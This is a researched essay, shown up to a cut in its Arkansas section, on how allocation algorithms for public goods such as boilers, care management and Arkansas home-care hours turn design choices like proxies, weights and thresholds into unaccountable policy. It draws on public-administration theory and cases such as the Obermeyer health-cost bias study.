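# Algorithms that allocate public resources: when administration becomes policy, and when efficient outcomes are wrong

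## What allocation systems do, and the old line between policy and administration

An allocation system is software that scores, ranks or matches people, or splits a budget, to decide who receives a scarce good. Governments use such systems to hand out donor organs, hours of home care, housing and medical coverage. An office with tens of thousands of applications cannot discuss each one at length. Bureaucracies have been turning people into files for centuries, as Raso and Adelmant (2024) point out, using tools such as the census and the passport. Computers changed who exercises judgment in sorting people, and at what point.

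### From a public aim to a decision letter

The council of an invented town votes £600,000 to replace broken boilers. A boiler costs £3,000, so the money buys 200, and a thousand households apply. The council's one-sentence aim is to protect residents' health from cold homes.

Nobody keeps a record of "harm from cold", so software cannot rank households by it. The town's analysts therefore first pick a *target variable*, a measurable outcome that they can train a model to predict. They choose emergency hospital admissions in winter because the hospital already counts those. The model uses past records to estimate how many admissions a new boiler would prevent in each household, and that estimate is the household's score. The software then sorts the thousand scores from highest to lowest. The budget sets the cut-off at place 200, and every household receives a letter.

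The household at place 201 gets a refusal, and the letter will most likely give the reason as a score below the threshold. That is accurate, but the threshold has nothing to do with how cold a house must be before it makes someone ill. It marks the place where the money ran out. Had the council voted another £3,000, the same family with the same score would have received an approval. (The gap between places 200 and 201 may also be smaller than the model's error.)

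Hospital admissions are a *proxy* here, a target variable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. A man who lives an hour from the hospital and avoids doctors may be as cold and ill as his neighbours, but he has no admissions on record, so the model gives him a low score.

The *objective function* is the quantity that a system is built to make as large or as small as possible. In the simplest version of the boiler scheme, it is the total number of admissions prevented. For each household, b is the number of admissions that a boiler would prevent, and x is the decision, which equals 1 if the household gets a boiler and 0 if it does not. The software looks for the set of decisions that makes the sum of b × x over all households as large as possible without spending more than £600,000.

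A *weight* is a number that sets how much one person, group or aim counts against another in that sum. Suppose two households want the last boiler. It would cut the chance of admission by 10 percentage points for each member of a couple in their seventies, preventing 0.20 admissions on average. For a mother and her two children, it would cut the chance by 5 points each, preventing 0.15. If everyone counts the same, the couple gets the boiler. If the council counts a child's admission as twice as bad as an adult's, the family's total becomes 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25, and the family gets it, even though the medical estimates haven't changed. Leaving weights out of the formula is also a choice, because it gives every admission a weight of one.

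A *constraint* is a condition that the allocation must meet, however much that lowers the value of the objective function. The council might rule that no home with a baby may go without heating. A household with a baby then gets its boiler however low its score, and the software allocates the rest of the money to prevent as many admissions as possible. The total number of admissions prevented can stay the same or fall as a result, but it cannot rise. If the council instead gave homes with babies extra weight, a large enough benefit elsewhere could still take priority.

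### Formulas, trained models and language models

The town could build its scheme in different ways. The oldest is a fixed scoring formula, which might give three points for chronic lung disease, two for a child under five, and one for each year on the waiting list. Somebody chose those points, and an applicant who has the scoring sheet can check the result by hand.

The version with hospital records uses a trained predictive model and an optimiser. A learning algorithm fits the model to past cases, and the fitted formula is usually too long for anyone to read. The optimiser, a separate program, searches for the allocation with the best value of the objective function. Someone still types the weights and constraints into a file as numbers, but the learning algorithm derives the link between a household's circumstances and its score from the data.

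A third, newer option is for an official to give the applications to a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose AI model trained on text, describe the council's aim in a paragraph, and ask for a ranking. The ranking will favour some claims over others even though nobody has written down an objective function. To find out what weights the ranking implies, someone has to run many varied cases through the model and compare the results.

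Systems can combine these methods in practice. A fixed formula may take its points from a statistical study, and an LLM may only read the files and fill in a formula's inputs. The distinction still helps outsiders know where to look for the choices, which may be on the score sheet, in a configuration file, or visible only in the pattern of outputs.

### Wilson, Goodnow and Weber

In the boiler scheme, the council's vote is *policy*, a choice about which aims to pursue and whose claims come first. Posting the letters is *administration*, which carries out aims that someone with authority has already chosen. The analysts' work lies somewhere between the two, and scholars of government were arguing over such work long before anyone automated it.

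The classic statement of the line between policy and administration is *The Study of Administration* (1887) by Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist and later US president. American parties still handed out many government jobs to their supporters, and Wilson's essay gave a theory to reformers who wanted a trained, permanent civil service instead. He argued that politics should set the tasks of administration but not interfere with the offices that perform them. Administration, in his view, covers only the detailed execution of the government's broad plans. It therefore includes assessing and collecting a tax, but not passing the law that imposes it.

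Wilson wrote that the administrator "is not and ought not to be a mere passive instrument", and he compared the official to a cook, whom the householder must trust to manage the fires and the ovens. He also admitted that anyone who tries to draw the line inside a real department soon gets lost in exceptions and qualifications. He thought wide discretion was safe when it was concentrated in an identifiable person, because the public would then know whom to praise or blame. Power divided into small shares becomes obscure, he argued, and therefore irresponsible. With software, it is hard to identify who holds the discretion, because a vendor, an analyst and a committee may each have set one of the numbers it uses.

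In *Politics and Administration*, Frank Goodnow (1900) defined politics as the expression of the state's will and administration as the execution of it. He held that the two functions can be separated cleanly but the bodies that perform them cannot, because a body whose main job is execution usually settles the details of the state's will as well. Those details must conform to the general principles the legislature has laid down. By that standard, the boiler analysts may choose hospital admissions as their target, since the council asked them to prevent harm to health. It is less clear whether they may give children double weight, because the council's sentence mentions residents but not age.

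The German sociologist Max Weber proposed a matching ethic for officials. They could argue against an order, but then had to carry it out conscientiously and leave the fight over aims to politicians, who answer for them. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, reads Weber as wanting the separation for the sake of politics, to keep room for charismatic leaders who would otherwise have no place in modern government. Most American scholars did not know this version, because Weber's essays on bureaucracy and on politics as a vocation did not appear in an English collection until 1946, when those scholars were already attacking their own version.

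### What the critics attacked

Luther Gulick, an American scholar of administration, argued in 1933 that any government employee who has discretion must therefore make policy. Paul Appleby went further in 1949, writing that officials at each level of a hierarchy regard whatever their own level or a higher one decides as policy, and whatever they can leave to a lower level as administration. In the example, the council would call the choice of target variable a technical detail, while the programmer who receives it from the analysts would call it policy. On Appleby's account, an outside observer finds both policy and administration at every level, so the distinction seems to disappear.

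Herbert Simon (1997), in *Administrative Behavior*, first published half a century earlier, offered a replacement. He divided each decision into its parts, whereas older writers had tried to divide the government. A decision contains value judgments (also called value premises) insofar as it selects final goals, and factual judgments (factual premises) insofar as it concerns how to reach them. A city planning a new street must decide how much traffic safety counts against speed and construction cost, and it must also find out how long each kind of pavement lasts. Engineers can answer the question about pavement, but their expertise doesn't settle how much safety should count.

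Simon warned that problems do not reach an administrator with questions of fact and value already separated, and the boiler scheme is an example. The number of admissions that a boiler prevents is a question of fact, and the analysts can check their estimate against what happens next winter. Giving children double weight is a value judgment, which hospital data cannot settle. The proxy involves both, because it rests on a factual claim that admissions track harm from cold and on a judgment that suffering which doesn't lead to an admission can be left out of the count.

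His most useful example is a municipal recreation department that wants to improve children's health, give them good uses for their leisure and prevent delinquency, and has similar aims for adults. Its administrator may never have compared these aims, but if the programme emphasises athletics for adolescent boys, the administrator's decisions amount in practice to "a particular set of weights for these objectives". A public body therefore always has weights, whether or not anyone chose them. Somebody writing an objective function has to specify the weights, which at least allows other people to read them. An LLM that produces a ranking without an objective function is more like the recreation department, because its weights are implicit in the ranking.

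Dwight Waldo, in *The Administrative State* (1948), challenged another premise of the old doctrine, that officials could pursue efficiency without taking sides. His question was "Efficiency for what?", as quoted in the publisher's description of Rosenbloom and McCurdy's *Revisiting Waldo's Administrative State*. A method is efficient only at producing a particular result. Allocating the 200 boilers to prevent the most hospital admissions may be an inefficient way to cut fuel bills. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, had made the point more brutally by saying that Belsen and Dachau were efficient by one scale of values. Economists define efficiency exactly, but under each definition someone must still decide what counts as a benefit.

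By the 1950s critics commonly called the distinction outdated. Overeem thinks they won too easily, partly because they had changed its terms. Wilson, Goodnow and Weber wanted to separate administration from *politics*, but critics from Gulick onwards attacked the separation of administration from *policy*, a much stricter demand that working officials obviously fail to meet. Overeem also argues that the distinction was always a norm, so showing that people break it does not refute it. He grants that a norm with no connection to reality would be useless, but cites studies in which politicians and officials still describe their roles as different.

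The argument about changed terms matters more to the history of ideas than to allocation systems, where the dispute really is about policy in the wide sense. The argument about norms applies well to these systems. A government that defends its software as administration has to show that someone with authority over the aims made the value choices in it, or knew of them and accepted them. It does not have to show that the designers made no value choices, which would be hopeless after Simon. Whether someone with that authority made or accepted the choices is a question of fact about each system, and the answer can differ between parts of the same system.

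### From the counter clerk to the system designer

*Discretion* is the freedom that rules leave an official to choose between lawful outcomes. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described how much discretion officials at the bottom of the hierarchy have, such as the welfare workers and police officers who deal with citizens face to face. He called them street-level bureaucrats. They have too many cases for the time available, so they invent routines for coping, and those routines effectively become the public policy that citizens experience.

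In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis asked what happens to this discretion when computers take over decisions from officials. One of their cases is the Dutch office for student grants. Its officials once knew many applicants personally, phoned them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for an education too.

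The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print decisions. Automating one step required standard inputs from the step before it, so the office kept formalising more of the assessment. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. From then on a person examined an application only if the student lodged an objection. Speeding fines changed similarly in 1990. Previously, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate, the amount is fixed, and the law no longer allows that reduction.

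Much of this was an improvement. Nobody at the new grants office could look out of the window at a student's car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported them fully. Where the support was incomplete, officials relied on it too heavily and made most of their errors. But somebody still had to decide which definitions to use, how to express a vague statutory term in code, and which databases to link. Bovens and Zouridis call the people who do this system-level bureaucrats, and argue that they make policy as the clerks did before them. The designers of the student-grant software, for instance, built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court rejected. A misreading in the software affects every applicant the rule covers, not only those handled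 by one clerk.

Bovens and Zouridis also report that there was no explicit debate on whether these changes were desirable. Politicians approved new regulations and computer investments one at a time. They therefore treat the designers' discretion mainly as a problem of political control. The designers write general rules, and a court that reviews the legality of individual decisions is a poor check on those rules.

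The evidence comes from two Dutch agencies, and the claim is limited to "decision factories" that process large numbers of similar cases under detailed law. *Automated Discretion*, a follow-up by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), reports that computers settled 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of some 11 million annual tax returns. In both systems, programmers had been adding to old code for so many years that the decision rules were almost untraceable, and even IT experts could not isolate them from the rest of the process. These systems fall well short of Wilson's condition for safe discretion, that the public can find the person responsible.

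The same chapter, however, cites 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that operational staff in automated agencies kept some freedom to interpret, and that the technology had hidden their discretion more than it had moved it. An official who decides how to describe a case on a form can still influence the result. Formal authority also remains with ministers and senior managers, who must approve each new application that the engineers propose. The value of their approval depends on whether they understand which choices the software contains, and Zouridis and colleagues call for research on that relationship.

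Dutch student-grant law was easy to automate because it had if-then rules, such as "if the parents earn this much, the grant is that much." Bovens and Zouridis expected laws that only list interests for an official to weigh to be hard to automate. Target variables and objective functions can get around that difficulty by turning a goal such as "protect residents from harm" into something software can compute. The designers then have to decide what the legislature left open, including whose harm counts and for how much. Can such a system settle matters of policy while the government presents it as administration? And if the software finds the best possible value of its objective function, how can the resulting allocation still be morally or culturally objectionable?

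## How design choices become policy choices

The argument that software can settle policy under the name of administration has five premises.

1. Whoever allocates a scarce good has to rank the claims on it.
2. The law usually leaves that ranking partly open.
3. The people who build an allocation system close it, by choosing weights, proxies and thresholds.
4. Closing it is policy, because it decides whose claims come first.
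5. Vendors or technical staff often do the closing, outside any process designed for making policy.

If all five premises are true of a system, its builders have made policy and the government has treated their work as administration. The policy may still be good. Someone can defend a particular system against this charge by showing that any one of the premises is false for that system.

### What scarcity and the law leave to decide

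A council with 200 boilers and a thousand applicants could draw lots instead of ranking them. It would still have decided who could enter the draw, and that a household with a newborn deserves the same chance as a household of healthy adults. A queue also ranks people, by when they applied. So allocating a scarce resource always involves ranking people, if a tie counts as a ranking. A pension paid to everyone over a certain age does not require this, because one person's pension does not use up another's.

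A more serious objection is that the legislature can do the ranking itself. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017) argues that when a statute fixes the objective, officials can use an algorithm as a measuring instrument, much as an inspector uses a weighbridge to check a lorry against the legal weight limit. If the town council had voted to give boilers to the 200 households where they would prevent the most emergency admissions, its analysts would have had to estimate those admissions and decide little else. Anyone who disliked the target could have complained to the councillors who chose it.

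The comparison works wherever lawmakers have named something measurable. Often they write "need", "appropriate" or "at risk" instead, and anyone who builds a tool to measure need has to decide what need is. Even when the target is well defined, someone has to decide which errors are worse. A weighbridge is so accurate that people rarely have to ask whether fining an innocent driver is worse than missing a guilty one, but a model that predicts illness produces enough false alarms and missed cases for the choice between them to matter. The argument relies on the word "usually", but finding out how much a given law leaves open requires reading that law.

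### Five places where builders decide

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) identifies five points at which designing a machine-learning system involves policy choices. Most of its examples come from police and courts, where the software classifies people rather than allocating a scarce good, but the same choices come up in the boiler scheme.

One design choice is what the system optimises, and over which population. A model fitted to everybody tends to miss patterns that are normal in a small group, as when a US model for detecting food-stamp fraud flagged shops whose customers had unusual shopping habits. Choosing whether to fit one model or several therefore means choosing whom the system will serve well. Judges in Wisconsin consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, when sentencing offenders. A report to the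 state had stressed that the program needed checking against Wisconsin's own population, but the state used it without doing so. If the town's analysts bought a model fitted to hospital records from a warmer city, it might also be inaccurate for the local population.

Choosing the target variable is also a policy choice. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but nobody observes every crime, so developers train their models to predict re-arrest. American police have historically watched communities of colour more closely than white ones, so two people who behave identically can have different arrest records. A model that predicts re-arrest reproduces that difference in its risk scores, which courts then use in sentencing.

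Each type of model comes with assumptions. PredPol, a program that dozens of US police departments adopted to forecast where crimes would happen, uses mathematics from seismology. It treats each crime as either a background event or an aftershock of an earlier one, and it assumes that aftershocks become rarer with time and distance. Earthquakes follow this pattern, but burglaries may not. A department that buys the program also adopts its theory of crime, probably without anyone there having argued for it.

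Builders also choose the data. Researchers who reviewed COMPAS for California's prison department found that the sample left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including people with mental health classifications. Much of the information was reported by offenders themselves, with no protection against exaggeration. Mulligan and Bamberger consider the use of traits such as sex and race an especially weighty choice. A developer may include sex because it improves predictions, but American constitutional law does not accept statistical accuracy alone as a reason for treating men and women differently.

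The last point at which a design choice can become a policy choice is the interface between the software and the official who uses it. Amazon sold police departments a face-matching program, Rekognition, that by default reported a match when its confidence score reached 80 per cent. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used this default, the program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests, and a disproportionate number of them were Black or Latino. In its manual, Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 per cent for many police uses and suggested that 80 might suit an app for sorting family photographs. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Data can't settle which mistake is worse, so a department that kept the default was making a policy choice, even if nobody there had considered the question.

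### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The choices behind one proxy, who made them and what followed are particularly well documented. Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These services are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Both private hospitals and government agencies have adopted them.

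The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Estimating benefit is difficult because it requires working out how each patient would do with and without the programme, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Databases do not record need either, so the developer of one widely used product trained its model to predict the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need.

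Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined this product at a large academic hospital. They had the inputs, the objective function, the scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get for commercial software. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. For scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

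The researchers tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Let R be the score, H the patient's actual state of health and E an average. An unbiased score requires

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score should, on average, be equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that they were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent.

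The target variable explains the gap. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20 on average), but their care cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and went to the emergency department almost twice as often. Unequal access to care had kept spending on Black patients low relative to their illness, and an accurate forecast of spending reproduced that disparity. The models predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to a 2025 follow-up, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have passed the software.

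The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating swaps between patients. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

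That result also depends on a choice of weights. A simple count gives every chronic condition a weight of one, so high blood pressure counts as much as heart failure. Doctors can also record conditions only in patients they see. People with poor access to care are likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap may have been wider than the measured one.

Whether spending was the right thing to predict also depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wanted to cut its bills would have had good reason to enrol the patients likely to cost most, and hospitals did value care management partly because it was thought to save money. But the software's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and spending was a poor target for that. By choosing to predict spending, the developer favoured saving money over finding those people at every hospital that used the scores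 to fill its programme.

The researchers' main repair was to change what the algorithm predicted. They retrained it on a combination of health and cost, and the bias fell by 84 per cent, HealthExec reported. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and the retrained version reduced that to fewer than 8,000. The 2025 follow-up tested whether a hospital could spot such a problem with little data. It compared three possible targets (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. The sample was large enough to identify the least biased target, so a buyer could run this check before anyone trains the full model.

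### Officials made these choices before

People also made choices of this kind without software. A doctor who referred patients to a nurse in 1990 had some idea of who needed one, and nobody could inspect it. Simon's recreation department used weights that its administrator may never have worked out, and the Dutch grant clerks had their theory about girls and sewing. One can object that the builders of a system only settle a question that officials had already settled, and do so more openly.

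Obermeyer's team could trace a racial gap to a single design decision because a computer had stored the inputs and scores, and the team could rerun the ranking with a different target. Code can expose a trade-off that would stay hidden in the private judgments of several hundred doctors, which nobody can rerun. This is a real argument for using it.

This kind of exposure, however, depends on someone having access and looking. The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Patients whom the software had passed over could hardly have discovered why on their own.

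Software can also make a choice last longer. Clerks' judgment shifts when new research appears or a new government takes office. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that even a model that keeps learning remains tied to the goal and assumptions its designers fixed. An agency may change its view of good practice while its software continues to apply the old one.

So the objection refutes the view that these offices began making policy only when they got computers. It gives less support to the view that the work is administration, because Bovens and Zouridis count what the clerks did as policymaking too.

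### Which choices are too small to count

Programmers make thousands of decisions, and the word "policy" would be useless if it covered all of them. Choosing a file format, for example, should not require a public hearing. To identify the choices that matter, Mulligan and Bamberger take two tests from American court rulings on when a government agency has to give reasons and consult the public.

The first test is whether a choice limits what officials can decide later. In the early 1970s the US Board of Parole issued a table showing how many months a prisoner would serve. It sorted offences into six classes of severity and prisoners into four classes, using a score that anyone could compute mechanically. The board argued that the table needed no public consultation because it was only a general statement of policy or a matter of internal procedure. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole*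 (1974), a federal appeals court disagreed. It held that the interested public should have had a chance to take part because the criteria would substantially affect who went free, though it did not call them unfair. In 1987 the same court took a similar view of the contaminant levels that the Food and Drug Administration would tolerate in food. The agency called those levels non-binding, but setting a precise number had limited its discretion in practice.

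The other test is whether the choice between methods rests on a value judgment. A US regulation required owners of dangerous animals to build fences "appropriate" to them. An internal Department of Agriculture memorandum then required the fences to be eight feet high, though nothing in the word "appropriate" implies eight feet rather than seven. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), Judge Richard Posner described this as translating a general norm into a number. The more specific the number, he argued, the harder it is to present it as already implied by the regulation.

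Almost any software limits discretion to some degree, so the test from *Pickus* alone would cover too much, and most cases depend on the question about value judgments. Mulligan and Bamberger combine the two, focusing on design choices that take future discretion away from an agency, especially when a number or a method reflects a value judgment that neither the statute nor technical knowledge requires. These are tests for a legal duty in one country, but they also work reasonably well as a guide to which design choices count as policy.

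In the boiler scheme, the choice of sorting routine is trivial, because any correct routine puts the same scores in the same order. Giving children double weight is policy by both tests. The rule for breaking ties is a less obvious case. If places 200 and 201 have the same score and the programmer lists equal scores by application number, the last boiler goes to whichever family applied earlier. Families who heard about the scheme late, perhaps because they do not read the council's website, will lose every tie with earlier applicants. The programmer may think of this rule as housekeeping, but could quickly ask the council whether it prefers a coin toss.

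### Buying policy as a product

In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court had sentenced after consulting COMPAS. The federal government's lawyers had conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised a serious constitutional question, but they advised the Court not to take the case because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". The case had already gone through Wisconsin's supreme court, and no judge had been able to establish what COMPAS did with gender, which the state's judges may not use in sentencing. Mulligan and Bamberger looked for evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the matter, found none, and concluded that the state had left it to the vendor.

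Purchasing law makes it easy for an agency to set policy through software without consulting the public. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a draft and take public comments, but the Act exempts contracts and internal management. Procurement rules aim at a good price and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. A choice of target variable might therefore require months of consultation if an agency wrote it into a regulation, but none if the agency bought software that already included it. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, has described its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" on which it need not consult the public. The Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the service, asked without success for the policies in its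 software to go through the same vetting as its written instructions.

The best evidence of how much agencies know about the algorithms they have bought comes from *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018). Brauneis and Goodman filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programmes that 42 agencies used in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both its predictive algorithms, including every factor and its weight, and substantial detail about how they were developed. Of the sixteen courts asked about one risk-assessment tool, only one provided any information, and most claimed that the law exempted them. According to Mulligan and Bamberger's summary, the documents indicated that in most cases the agencies had no access to the algorithm or the model's design. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how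 anyone would measure its success.

An agency that cannot say what problem its model is meant to solve would find it hard to show that someone with authority chose the objective. But a missing record does not prove that nobody discussed the matter, and an agency may withhold a document it has. The requests also covered more than the allocation of scarce goods.

More recent interviews suggest that the conditions have lasted. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI tools, even though the sample leaned towards large cities, which probably have more technical staff than small ones. The cities bought AI through long-established procedures that also cover pencils and school buses. Purchases below a set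 cost can skip the usual checks, so employees could acquire cheap or free tools with little scrutiny. A price limit that makes sense for pencils is a poor guide to the importance of software, because a general-purpose chatbot costs very little and officials have begun to use such tools in work as serious as child welfare cases.

A mayor or department head who signs a contract for software may know nothing of the value choices inside it. The signature therefore doesn't establish that an accountable person approved those choices, as defenders of the present arrangements can argue. Allegheny County's reply to the records request shows that a government can know what is in its models, and some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had begun to add AI-specific criteria to their purchasing. The premise about vendors therefore describes a common practice that governments can change,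 and it will already be false of some systems.

### Three meanings of "dictate"

The complaint that an algorithm dictates who gets help can mean three different things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

They may mean that designers' choices affect very many people. The developer of the hospital software chose a target variable, and the software then applied that choice to every patient in every hospital that used it. This does not require the machine to want anything or exercise judgment. People made the choice, even if a trade secret conceals what they chose. Almost all the evidence for the five premises concerns dictation in this sense.

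Officials may stop questioning an algorithm's output, so that a score meant as advice decides the case in practice. Mulligan and Bamberger describe rules that require a judge who departs from a risk score to justify the decision on the record. Agreeing with the score takes less time and is safer for the judge, who will take the blame if a person released against the program's advice commits another crime. How often officials defer depends on human behaviour and incentives, and a printed table can also lead them to defer. Long before anyone had trained a model for such decisions, the court in *Pickus* worried that parole guidelines would narrow the decision-maker's "field of vision".

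Or they may mean that a system pursues an objective that nobody chose. A learning algorithm can score well on its designer's objective function by using a rule that nobody expected. When developers train a model on an agency's past decisions, Mulligan and Bamberger explain, it learns to predict the outcomes without learning the reasons for them. If the Dutch grant office had trained a model on its old files, the model would probably have learned to award less to girls. Deleting the column for sex might not have helped, because the model could have inferred an applicant's sex from the course of study. The office would then have had a policy on girls that no programmer had written and no living official had decided to adopt, although people would still have chosen to train on those files and to skip the test that would have revealed the pattern.

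In a stronger version of this last meaning, the system acquires an aim of its own and adjusts its outputs to advance it. Only this version requires the machine to have agency. A scoring model of the kind that hospitals and courts have bought cannot pursue an aim, because it takes in a file, returns a number and stops. None of the five premises requires that ability.

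## Two disputes over whether a system was policy: Arkansas home care and Medicare approvals

Until the end of 2015, Arkansas state nurses visited disabled people at home and decided how many hours of help each would get per week. In January 2016 the state began using a scoring formula to set those hours. Ten years later the federal government began paying technology companies to check whether certain treatments qualified for coverage under Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Opponents of each change asked an official body to rule that the government should have given proper notice first, to the public in Arkansas and to Congress in the Medicare case.

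### How Arkansas sorted people into groups

Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, funded jointly by the federal and state governments. In Arkansas, a Medicaid programme called ARChoices pays carers to help frail and disabled people with tasks such as washing and eating, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. The programme is limited to 8,176 people, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who sued the state. The state estimated that the programme's services cost an average of about $8,500 per person, compared with $47,580 for nursing home services.

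The nurses originally asked about 30 questions and used their own judgment to set the hours of care. In 2013 the state gave them a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but they still set the hours. From 2016 a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) used the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, and each group had a fixed number of weekly hours. The nurses still asked the questions but could no longer change the hours.

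The software used only about 60 of the answers. Some recorded how much help a person needed with a task, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Others recorded diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, or treatments such as dialysis. The software used a branching chart to assign each person to a group based on these answers. For some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on a single question led to a different branch and dozens fewer hours of care a month.

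Which people belong in the same group is mostly a question of fact in Simon's sense, because researchers can measure whether the members need similar amounts of care. Deciding how many hours a group gets also requires a judgment about how much care the public should pay for. The state's Department of Human Services set those numbers itself. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set them.

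ARChoices merged two older programmes, according to *Court Ordered Information*, a web page that a judge ordered the Arkansas Department of Human Services to publish. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) approved the merger on the understanding that the state would start using "an objective tool" to allocate hours.

### Who lost hours

In May 2016 the department reviewed the results and found that 47 per cent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. It told a court that it did not regularly keep such data, and it released no figures on the size of the cuts or of the increases other people received. Without those figures, nobody outside the department could tell whether the formula had reduced total care or mainly moved it between people.

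People with severe disabilities seem to have lost the most. About 100 recipients went to Legal Aid within a year, and most had been getting at least 40 hours a week before cuts of 20 to 60 per cent. People who seek a lawyer are not a representative sample, but the guide also reports that nobody had qualified for the new scale's maximum of 81 hours by September 2016, and that only 158 people were in the group with 46 hours. Under one of the older programmes, nurses could award up to 56 hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours to 32 although her condition had not improved.

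Seven recipients who sued the state put their average loss at 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of the 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and missing treatments, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

Officials said the formula was more objective than the nurses, whose discretion had left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of such bias. The Dutch grant clerks who gave girls less money show that the worry is reasonable. But that worry is a reason to treat similar people alike, and the department could have done so by giving everyone in a group 20 hours of care or by giving them all 40.

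### Mistakes and a disputed omission

The recipients' lawyers discovered errors only by going to court. At a federal trial in October 2016, Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had developed the grouping system, worked out the correct group for Ethel Jacobs, one of the recipients, and got a different result from the state's software. The state's lawyers admitted a mistake and said the department would restore her hours.

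The company that set up the state's software used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and it also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that these problems reduced the hours of care for hundreds of people. The cerebral palsy fault was clearly a programming error, because the software did not compute what its designers intended. The diabetes omission is harder to classify. Fries later told the state that it had reduced care for about 19 per cent of recipients, but he did not call it an error, since New York used the same version. If he is right, the company chose between two legitimate formulas. The company's president said that, as far as they knew, they were doing it the right way.

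Nobody in charge appears to have known that there was a choice. According to Legal Aid, the director of the state division that ran the programme and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. So although they had authority over the programme, they could hardly have accepted the value judgments in the algorithm.

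Appeals did little to help. At one point before the federal ruling, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, counted 196 appeals, of which nine had succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds. In Idaho, where a similar tool cut some people's home-care budgets by as much as 42 per cent, the state at first refused to reveal the formula because it was a trade secret. A lawyer there told The Markup that officials hearing appeals would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

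### What the Arkansas courts held

Jacobs's two main complaints in the federal case were that the state was cutting her care without standards that a recipient could find out, and that its letters did not explain the cut. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed the complaint about standards and upheld the one about letters. He ordered the department to write in plain terms, refer to the method when explaining why it was reducing someone's benefits, and be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health. The department rewrote its letters and kept using the formula.

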